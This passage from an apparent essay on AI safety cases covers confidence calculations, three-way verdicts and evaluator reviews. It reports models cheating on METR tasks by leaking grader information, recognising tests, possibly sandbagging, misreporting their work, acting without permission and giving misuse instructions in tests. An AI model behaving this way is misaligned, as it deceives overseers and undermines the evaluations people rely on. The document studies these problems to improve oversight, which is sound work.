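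Strong evidence for a claim does not always justify high confidence in it. If a claim starts with a probability of 1 per cent, results that are ten times as likely when it is true as when it is false raise that probability to only about 9 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, therefore assess both strength and confidence. They use a confirmation measure, which shows how strongly the evidence supports the claim, to help decide whether to accept the evidence. They then use the probability of the claim given that evidence as their confidence in the claim.

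A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be expected if the claim were true but surprising given the first piece alone. Barrett and colleagues imagine a developer that looks for new attacks in criminal chat groups and in alerts from corporate security teams. If the same attacks always appear in both, the second source adds very little. Several of the Gemini tests depended on noticing the same configuration file, so they provide much less evidence than an equal number of unrelated tests would.

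Experts still have to supply the probabilities, and the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case thought these were too subjective to publish. Assurance 2.0 also does not specify how high a measure must be.

### How doubt accumulates

A top-level claim usually requires many sub-claims to be true. Suppose it requires twenty, and reviewers are 99 per cent confident in each. If the sub-claims are independent, confidence that all of them are true is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. If they are not independent, confidence is still at least 80 per cent, because the twenty 1 per cent doubts can add up to at most 20 per cent. It could be as high as 99 per cent if the sub-claims would all fail together or not at all.

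Barrett and colleagues call these calculations the "product" and the "sum of doubts". The sum of doubts is a standard lower bound that also holds for correlated claims, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain, so Barrett and colleagues are wrong to write that both calculations assume independence.

The seven-day argument contained seven elements that needed a probability: the three stages, a side-claim about the evidence for each stage, and the side-claim about delay. Barrett and colleagues gave them illustrative values between 60 and 90 per cent, whose product was about 17 per cent. The doubts added up to more than 100 per cent, so the lower bound was zero. For the whole fragment to reach 95 per cent, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent. In a case with 100 such elements, each would need about 99.95 per cent.

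Anyone would struggle to justify being 99.3 per cent sure that executives would take a profitable model offline within a day, because there is little data on such decisions and the conditions would differ each time. Even 95 per cent confidence may be far too low, as the example of the 1 in 200 risk shows.

Under these calculations, confidence also falls when a developer writes down an assumption it had left unstated, even though the argument has become clearer and the system has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either calculation for general use, partly because the results depend so little on the content of the argument. Their new method takes account of why each sub-claim is there. For example, testing and a code inspection can back each other up if both support the same claim. If two arguments are each 90 per cent likely to be sound, either would be enough on its own,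 and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that at least one is sound is 99 per cent.

This is an improvement, but AI developers will struggle to find arguments whose flaws are unrelated. If a model can recognise tests and underperform on them, many test results could be invalid at once. An argument from the physical limits of a robot would still hold, and so would one from restricted permissions, provided the model could not get round the restrictions.

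### Which doubts to tackle first

Safety teams have limited time, so Barrett and colleagues propose an order for dealing with defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes to the system or the case. Teams then rank the rest with a score:

(probability that the defeater is correct + effect on confidence of refuting it) ÷ effort needed to resolve it

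Each quantity runs from 0 to 1, and teams may give them different weights. In the seven-day example, the researchers supposed that refuting the doubt about monitoring would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 per cent, while refuting the doubt about executives would raise it to 20. With their other illustrative values, the scores were:

| Defeater | Probability | Effect | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
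| New attacks may go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Executives may not follow the shutdown procedure | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate monitoring first. This order is sensible, but the formula is flawed because it adds probability to effect. The effects are so much smaller than the probabilities that they hardly influence the score. A trivial defeater with a probability of 0.9, an effect of 0.01 and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.52 and go to the top of the list. Barrett and colleagues recommend trying different weights to see how much the order changes. Multiplying probability by effect would be better, as it would put the trivial defeater well below the one about monitoring.

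### The dispute over numbers

The best argument for numbers is that words can hide disagreement. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, officials were told that the plan had a "fair chance", and they understood the phrase in different ways. Numbers also show which part of an argument is weakest and let a team compare two versions of it. Even rough figures showed that the seven-day argument depended more on monitoring than on executives. A decision-maker may also have no choice but to use rough probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, makes this point about choices where doing nothing is only one of the options.

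On the other side, Bloomfield and Rushby cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers worried about how the rubber seals in its rockets would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that left out much of this uncertainty. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that people who proposed ways of calculating confidence usually illustrated them with examples but did not test them against experience, and that some of the methods gave implausible results. In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practising safety engineers. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one.

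Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method avoids the counterexamples in that review. It may, but that is not enough to justify trusting its confidence figures. We can trust the weather forecaster's 95 per cent because we can count how often the forecasts were wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for frontier AI safety cases, so nobody knows whether cases given 95 per cent confidence are right 95 per cent of the time.

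Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates less subjective by having AI models produce them. They set up a panel of 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, each assigned an expert role such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave an estimate, received a summary of the panel's answers and revised its own over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus. When asked about defeaters to the cyber template, the panel put the chance that developers have incentives against shutting a model down at 67 per cent, and ten repetitions of the exercise varied by only about six percentage points.

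That consistency could mislead a reader, because copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge and can repeat the same error ten times. The exercise shows that the procedure is reproducible, which is useful to an auditor, but not that 67 per cent is right. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to keep making such estimates for now, perhaps with help from AI.

One alternative is to count defeaters. Under a scheme called Baconian probability, a case would score 8|10 if the developer had resolved eight of its ten known defeaters. This avoids invented probabilities, but it counts a fatal flaw the same as a quibble, so a developer could improve the score by listing ten more quibbles and answering them all.

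On the present evidence, numerical estimates of confidence are useful within the safety team but a poor basis for approving a system. Barrett and colleagues largely agree, as do Bloomfield and Rushby. If the decision depends on a probability of harm, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to state that probability in the claim itself and argue for it there, as RobotCorp did. The developer can then support the claim with failure rates and engineering knowledge about the particular system, though readers will still want to know how far to trust that argument.

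### When no number is defensible

If a numerical confidence level can't be justified, the report should say so. It should then state the claimed risk with the assumptions it depends on, and list each open defeater with what would follow if it were correct, which is more useful to the reader than "high confidence". For the seven-day claim, the report would state that the model will be taken offline within a week only if monitoring finds the attack within a day, that past attacks have gone unnoticed for much longer, and that the attackers would still have access to the model in the meantime.

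For executives, Barrett and colleagues recommend a diagram that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of agreement among experts, alongside any figure for confidence. Agreement counts only among experts with different incentives, so a consensus within the company would not be enough. Like any verbal grade, the ratings are unclear unless the report explains what "high" means, and three good ratings could distract readers from one fatal defeater. Barrett and colleagues would add a signed statement in which the reviewer explains the judgment, the doubts explored and the evidence that would disprove it. They also advise writing "a 10 per cent chance of harm" rather than "a 90 per cent chance of no harm", because people accept more risk when they read the second. In their 2026 work on understanding, they also want decision-makers to record what they do not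 understand and whether it matters.

The report should also estimate how high the risk could be if the case is wrong, even if only as a range. A decision-maker can then work out how much confidence in the case is enough. Suppose the decision-maker will tolerate a total risk of 1 in 1,000, and the risk is 1 in 10,000 if the case is right but could be 1 in 10 if it is wrong. The reviewer would then have to be about 99.1 per cent confident in the case. Few reviewers could say whether their confidence is nearer 80 or 95 per cent, but many would know that it is not above 99 per cent, which is enough here to show that the case falls short. If independent safeguards kept the risk to 1 in 1,000 even when the case was wrong, the total would be tolerable however little the reviewer trusted the case, provided they trusted the safeguards.

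## Acceptable, unacceptable and unresolved

After working out a lower bound L and an upper bound U for a risk, a reviewer reaches a verdict by comparing both with the acceptance threshold T.

- If U is below T, the verdict is acceptable, because even the highest risk that fits the evidence is tolerable.
- If L is above T, the verdict is unacceptable, because even the lowest risk that fits the evidence is too high.
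- In all other cases, the verdict is unresolved.

A reviewer who can only judge cases acceptable or unacceptable has to give one of those verdicts to unresolved cases. Accepting them lets a developer pass by testing very little, but rejecting them means rejecting some systems that are safe.

### Four test results

Suppose the warehouse company decides that its automatic checks may miss at most 1 per cent of dangerous faults. A reviewer plants faults in the code and counts the misses. The upper bound is the miss rate at which so few misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time, which statisticians call a one-sided 95 per cent bound. When the checks miss none of n faults, the bound comes from a short equation:

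(1 − U)^n = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 faults U is 0.6 per cent, and for 100 faults it is 3 per cent. The lower bound is the miss rate at which so many misses would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Four possible results give these verdicts:

| Misses | Faults planted | Observed rate | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | Acceptable |
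| 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | Unresolved |
| 3 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.2% | 1.9% | Unresolved |
| 12 | 400 | 3% | 1.7% | 4.8% | Unacceptable |

The first three would pass on their observed rates alone. But checks with a true miss rate of 2 per cent would still catch every fault in the second test about 13 per cent of the time, and checks with a true miss rate of 1.5 per cent would do as well as those in the third test about 15 per cent of the time.

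To reach a verdict of acceptable, the reviewer needs at least 299 planted faults if the checks miss none, and at least 773 if they miss three. The reviewer should choose the number in advance or use a method that allows for repeated looks at the results. Otherwise the company could keep adding faults until the bound happened to fall below 1 per cent, and inadequate checks would pass more often than the intended 5 per cent of the time.

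Some verdicts will stay unresolved in practice. If the true miss rate were 0.9 per cent, the reviewer would have to plant about 27,000 faults to have an even chance of showing that the checks were acceptable. Improving the checks would probably take less work than planting that many faults.

These bounds cover only sampling error, the error that comes from testing a limited number of cases. They apply to the assistant's real faults only if the planted faults resemble them. If the planted faults are easier to spot, the 0.6 per cent bound would still be correct for planted faults, but checks that caught all 500 of them might miss one real fault in ten. Planting another 5,000 of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

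For most top-level claims about frontier models, reviewers have no simple count of failures, and their bounds depend partly on judgment. The rule still works with rough bounds, but the upper bound then has to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong. That possibility accounted for nearly all of the risk in the earlier 1 in 200 example.

### Why a verdict can be unresolved

A developer who hears only that the evidence is "inconclusive" will probably run more tests. More tests help if there is too little data, but other causes need different work.

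| Cause | Work that could resolve it |
|---|---|
| Too little data | Run more trials of the same kind |
| Conflicting data | Find out why the results differ, for example by running both tests on the same version of the system |
| A test that may not measure the risk | Build a different test, or show that results on this one predict behaviour in use |
| An ill-defined claim | Rewrite the claim before gathering more evidence |

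Doing the wrong work can make matters worse. For example, if a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running the test ten times as often will narrow the uncertainty interval around a misleading figure and make the result look more trustworthy. When a verdict has several causes, the developer should usually start with the claim, because its wording determines which data are relevant.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

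One worry about AI is that it might help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this worry in the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

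The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). These results leave open whether AI helped, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. They are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

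The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A rough calculation suggests they would have needed around 440 people in each group, instead of about 76, to raise that chance to 90 per cent.

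After seeing how few people had finished, the team pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. From this they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86 per cent. Other results also favoured the group with AI, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. In that group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of the others.

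Whether this uplift is acceptable depends on the threshold. The verdict is unresolved if the threshold is 1 (any increase in success is too much) or 2 (a doubling is too much), because both values lie inside the interval. If the threshold is 3 (only a tripling is too much), the verdict is acceptable, because the whole interval lies below it. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much uplift is meaningful, so people with different thresholds can reach different verdicts from the same data.

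A bigger trial would not remove this disagreement. If it narrowed the interval to between 1.3 and 1.5, people who set the threshold at 1 would call the uplift unacceptable, and people who set it at 2 would call it acceptable. To settle it, they would have to work out how many more successful attacks a given uplift would cause, which depends on how many people would try and how many would succeed without the system's help.

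Even the verdict for the highest threshold would be narrow. The trial covered models from mid-2025 and beginners with four hours of training in using them, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Two in five of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, though this might have helped. Hong and colleagues say their figures may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate. They are right, because an attacker may have a newer model and more practice with it. They write in their abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. This accurately describes what happened to these participants, but as a claim about the models it is unresolved if "substantially" means by a factor of less than about 2.6.

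### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

More participants would at least have narrowed the interval in the biology trial. METR (2026) had a different problem when it tried in June 2026 to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task. METR estimates it from a suite of mostly software tasks.

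GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

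| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The last figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

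METR had no threshold in hours. If a company had decided that a time horizon above 160 hours (four working weeks) was unacceptable, the verdict would be acceptable for the first row and unresolved for the second. The estimate in the third row is well above the threshold, but without a lower bound it does not show that the capability is unacceptable. These differences come from the scoring rule, so repeating the same tasks would not remove them.

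None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success may overstate that ability, because real work seldom comes with an answer hidden nearby. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors but left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, according to METR's January description of the suite, so it had few to lose. The obvious remedy is to close the loopholes and test the model again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR thinks their wording can affect how often a model cheats.

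Even so, METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this conclusion on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A claim can therefore be resolved even when one measurement fails, if other evidence bounds the risk. METR may well be right, but it did not publish an upper bound on the model's capability or say how far the best models were from the threshold, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the evidence bounds the risk.

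An earlier evaluation shows that an evaluator can reach a verdict despite a wide interval. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because it found no important changes in how OpenAI had built or trained it. The width of the interval matters little if the time horizon that would cause concern is measured in weeks, because even the upper figure is under six hours.

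### When the model recognises the test

In February 2026, commentators reported that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, had given no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model recognised its tests. This is accurate but leaves out part of the reason. According to a statement Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it received early versions of the model on 24 and 26 January. It saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, but the model often said that it thought it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that it could learn little without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time, so it decided not to give a formal assessment.

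The statement concludes that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6". This verdict is unresolved, and the statement clearly gives the cause. Without that sentence, readers would probably have found the absence of egregious misalignment reassuring. A well-behaved model and a badly behaved one that recognises tests could both have produced the same result, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

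The UK's AI Security Institute handled a similar problem differently. It spent three working days testing whether an early version of the model would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage. It also found that the model, when asked which of two conversations was an evaluation, was right 80 per cent of the time. The Institute reported the sabotage result along with its limitations: the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was sure it would not be caught, or might behave differently because it recognised the test. The claim that the model did not sabotage research on the Institute's tasks is acceptable, but the claim that it would not do so in real use remains unresolved.

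How serious this is depends partly on whether developers can build tests that models do not recognise. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes an exchange between Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind. Hobbhahn said it was getting harder to tell an aligned model from one that is responding to the test. Krier replied that test setups tend to share recognisable wording, so we should expect models to spot them. If Krier is right, more realistic tests would help, at least until models learn to recognise those too.

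Anthropic tried to reduce the problem by suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse, while other results changed little. This suggests that recognising tests had improved some of the model's scores. However, thezvi interprets the results as showing that the method mostly stopped the model from mentioning its suspicions and had little effect on unstated ones. If so, test recognition could affect the scores more than the experiment showed.

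Fewer signs of misbehaviour can also be worrying. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sensible, but a reviewer who finds both good and bad behaviour reassuring could never reach an unfavourable verdict. Reviewers can guard against this by writing down, before the test, which results would count for the claim and which against it.

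Anthropic has argued that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its assessment, a claim that METR reviewed. If the argument is sound, good test results are stronger evidence that the model is aligned. But the argument needs evidence other than the model's good behaviour in the same tests.

### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's determination that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research raises a different problem. The threshold is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out this ability, so the company relied mainly on the impressions of its staff. None of the 16 people it surveyed believed that the model could fully automate this work, even with the tool improvements they expected in the near future.

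The first answers were less uniform. According to the passages thezvi quotes, two people thought the model could already replace such a researcher in their field, three thought it likely within three months, and 11 thought it unlikely. Anthropic contacted the five who gave the first two answers. Each had an easier or different threshold in mind, or became more pessimistic on reflection. Since five of the 16 people misread the question or changed their minds, it probably needed better wording. If Anthropic contacted only those five, it would not have learned whether any of the other 11 had imagined too hard a threshold.

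The blogger's main objection is that the survey asked whether the model was more likely than not to meet the threshold, when the company needed to rule that possibility out. The objection is sound, because 16 people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would all answer no, giving the same result of none out of 16. Anthropic described a "gray zone" in which a clean rule-out was difficult and the margin to the threshold was unclear. In the terms used here, that is an unresolved verdict, despite the formal determination.

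### When tests disagree

Two evaluators can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its safety overview described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at keeping to actions the user has authorised. But the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the attacks took place in simulation.

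Both findings may be correct, because a model could respect its limits in ordinary office work and ignore them in a hacking exercise. Averaging the results would hide this difference. It is more useful to find out which conditions produce the bad behaviour and whether the claim covers them. If it does, good results under other conditions do not make up for the bad behaviour.

Tests of the biological knowledge of a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, produced a similar conflict. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while two outside groups got different results: Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects that the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. If so, the conflict came from a bad test, but the groups may instead have tested different skills. Running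 each group's tasks under the others' conditions would help to separate these explanations.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. In the parts of the interview that thezvi quotes, she said it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. She also said the model was better on "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits.

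Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which does not necessarily mean that OpenAI had found it dangerous. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. Without the scores or the bar, readers cannot tell whether the model was clearly below the bar or whether OpenAI was unable to show that it was above it.

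The answer also depends on the claim. Suppose the claim was that GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as honest and as careful about its limits as its predecessor. If the differences were larger than chance would explain, the tests showed that this was false and the model was unacceptable by that standard. But they did not show that releasing it would have posed an unacceptable risk of severe harm, because a model can mislead users about its work without being able to cause a catastrophe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business.

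Test awareness also weakens the comparison. GPT-6 Astra was remarkably aware of being evaluated, and Transformer reported concerns that it might have been pretending to behave well. If GPT-6.1 Astra recognised fewer of the tests, it could have scored worse without behaving any worse in use. Still, when models may recognise tests, bad results are usually more informative than good ones, because good behaviour may be a pretence, while a model that deceives its testers has shown that it will deceive people in at least some circumstances.

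OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Its scores were similar to those of GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising evaluations. Similar scores are weaker evidence of equal alignment if the newer model is better at recognising tests. On these facts, the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra is as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra is unresolved. OpenAI had other reasons for thinking the release safe enough, including stronger monitoring and tighter restrictions on the riskiest uses.

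### Auditors and security evaluators

Financial auditors have long had to report on evidence that may be incomplete. They examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether these contain material misstatements, which are errors or omissions large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no such problem, the opinion is "unmodified". International Standard on Auditing 705 covers the other cases, and distinguishes them by the kind of problem and by how far it spreads:

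| | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor's unmodified opinion corresponds roughly to a verdict of acceptable, an adverse opinion to unacceptable and a disclaimer to unresolved. Apollo's statement about Opus 4.6 is very close to a disclaimer. The qualified opinion has no counterpart in the three-verdict rule. In a qualified opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are sound except for a stated matter, such as stock in one warehouse that the auditor could not count.

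Safety reviewers could use something like it when a problem affects only part of a system's use. In pilot tests of Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic found that the model was easier to misuse when it operated a computer through windows and menus. In one test it filled in a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. A reviewer who was satisfied with the other evidence on misuse might call the model acceptable except when it operates a computer in this way. The same approach would not work if the model could recognise tests, because that could affect nearly every result about its behaviour.

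Auditors use the term "qualified opinion" both when they know of an error and when evidence is missing, so readers have to look at the explanation to find out which. The difference matters more in AI safety, because a developer has to fix a known fault but may only need to investigate a gap. A safety reviewer should therefore give any part excepted from the overall conclusion its own verdict, either unacceptable or unresolved.

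Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Under its manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), evaluators give each requirement a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive, and the product passes overall only if every verdict is a pass. Each verdict starts as inconclusive and stays that way until the evaluator has done enough work to change it. "Inconclusive" therefore mainly marks unfinished work, whereas a disclaimer can be an auditor's final opinion.

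This suits Common Criteria because its requirements are specific enough that an evaluator can usually tell whether a product meets them. The auditors' scheme suits frontier AI better, because evaluators may finish all their planned work and still not know whether the system is safe. But it would be worth starting every claim as unresolved, as Common Criteria does, so that nobody mistakes an untested model for one that has passed.

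METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute used neither scheme in their findings on these models. Each described its conclusion in its own words. One said it did not consider "any of these numbers" robust, another reported "no instances of research sabotage", and readers have to work out whether the two conclusions differ in kind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. Agreeing on common definitions of the verdicts would be a useful early task for it.

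### Objections to a third verdict

Companies can do more than release a model or withhold it. They can delay, release to fewer people, switch off some of the model's tools or pay for another test. The best choice depends on why the verdict is unresolved, so a reviewer who reports "unresolved" and gives the reason helps the company decide rather than just passing the problem on. A developer should change a model that has failed a sound test, but retraining a model to pass a bad test could make things worse.

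The objection is partly right, because somebody eventually has to act without knowing the answer. They need a default rule for what happens when the verdict is unresolved. Reviewers should still report an unresolved verdict as unresolved, because if they call it acceptable or unacceptable, the decision-maker will not know that the default applies.

A harder objection to answer is that a third verdict lets reviewers avoid judgment. Nobody gets blamed for a disaster after writing "unresolved", and an outside evaluator who depends on a developer's goodwill may prefer it to "unacceptable". A reviewer can nearly always find some remaining doubt to justify it. If every review ended in "unresolved", the verdicts would be useless.

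Without an "unresolved" option, a reviewer could still avoid a difficult judgment by choosing whichever of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" causes less trouble, and readers would have no sign that the evidence was weak. It would be better to keep the option but require the reviewer to state the bounds, identify why the result is unresolved and describe the evidence that would change the verdict. In the example of the automatic checks, a reviewer who found 12 misses in 400 could not honestly call the result unresolved, because the lower bound on the miss rate is above the threshold.

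The three verdicts are less useful when the threshold is extremely strict. Under the one-in-a-billion standard used in other industries, every frontier model will be unresolved, so a decision-maker cannot tell from the verdict alone which models are more dangerous. The bounds on each model's risk might still help. A reviewer who can show that one model's risk is below 1 in 10,000, but can only show that another's is below 1 in 100, has learned something useful even though neither has been shown to meet the threshold.

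## When a claim may be true but the case does not establish it

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

A reviewer can find that a claim is probably true and also that the submitted case does not show it. The reviewer can use anything he or she knows to judge whether the claim is probably true, but only the contents of the case to judge whether the case shows it. The decision-maker needs the first finding to act on this system. The developer needs the second because it will probably argue for its next system in the same way.

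The answers can combine in four ways. Suppose again that the warehouse company claims its automatic checks miss less than 1 per cent of dangerous faults:

| | The case shows it | The case does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is probably true | The checks caught all 500 planted faults, and the reviewer knows of nothing to the contrary. | The checks caught all 100 planted faults, which is too few. But the reviewer knows that another warehouse planted 2,000 in the same checks and had only three misses. |
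| The claim is probably false | The company reports that the checks caught all 500 planted faults, but the reviewer has learned that staff switch half of the checks off at night. | The checks missed 12 of 400 planted faults, and the company wrote that they "performed well". |

A safety case can be convincing even though its claim is false, if its reasoning is good but one of its stated facts is wrong. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, and it downgraded a safety verdict it had given itself in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). If the February case assumed those filters were on, a reviewer could have found no fault in its logic and still been wrong to approve it.

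It is safest for reviewers to state in one sentence both whether they think the claim is true and whether the case establishes it, as METR did in its May 2026 review, so that nobody can easily quote one answer without the other. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first report of this kind, stated that both reviews of it "ultimately endorse our assessment of the level of risk", and then mentioned the doubts about argument and evidence. That was a fair summary at the time, but a developer could write the same sentence about the May 2026 review, and readers would suppose that METR had approved the report under review. Reviewers could judge only the case, since their own opinion of the claim can lead them to accept a weak one, but writing only "not established" about a harmless system may cause needless alarm.

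### The first two reviews

The pilot report covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of later models.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. METR also asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions that an outsider could not check, and interviewed one employee who had not seen the company's answers. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

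Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR still had three significant and nine minor objections to the final version, down from six and 17 in an earlier round. But it considered the evidence for the main parts of the argument "rigorous enough in total", and agreed on the basis of the report that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was very low. Its agreement about Opus 4.1, however, relied on redacted information, so the public could not read the full case that persuaded METR.

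In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which covered eight pathways. Anthropic gave METR the five passages removed from the public version, another draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. After METR commented on the 11 February version, Anthropic revised the report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor objections from its review of the 3 March version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the February version, because it assesses the report as METR first received it.

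In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". METR added that several sub-claims were weak, and that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been public for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability.

The weakest sub-claim was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR marked its agreement as "Uncertain". It expected the model to recognise many of the tests as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it had not checked the two models the same way.

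The same information can make a claim more likely to be true and weaken the case for it, as one exchange during this review shows. Opus 4.6 had done much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic then told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

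METR did not say in March whether the report would have been enough on its own. "Less confident" could describe a fall from 99 per cent to 98 or to 60. METR was much clearer in its next review.

### The review of May 2026

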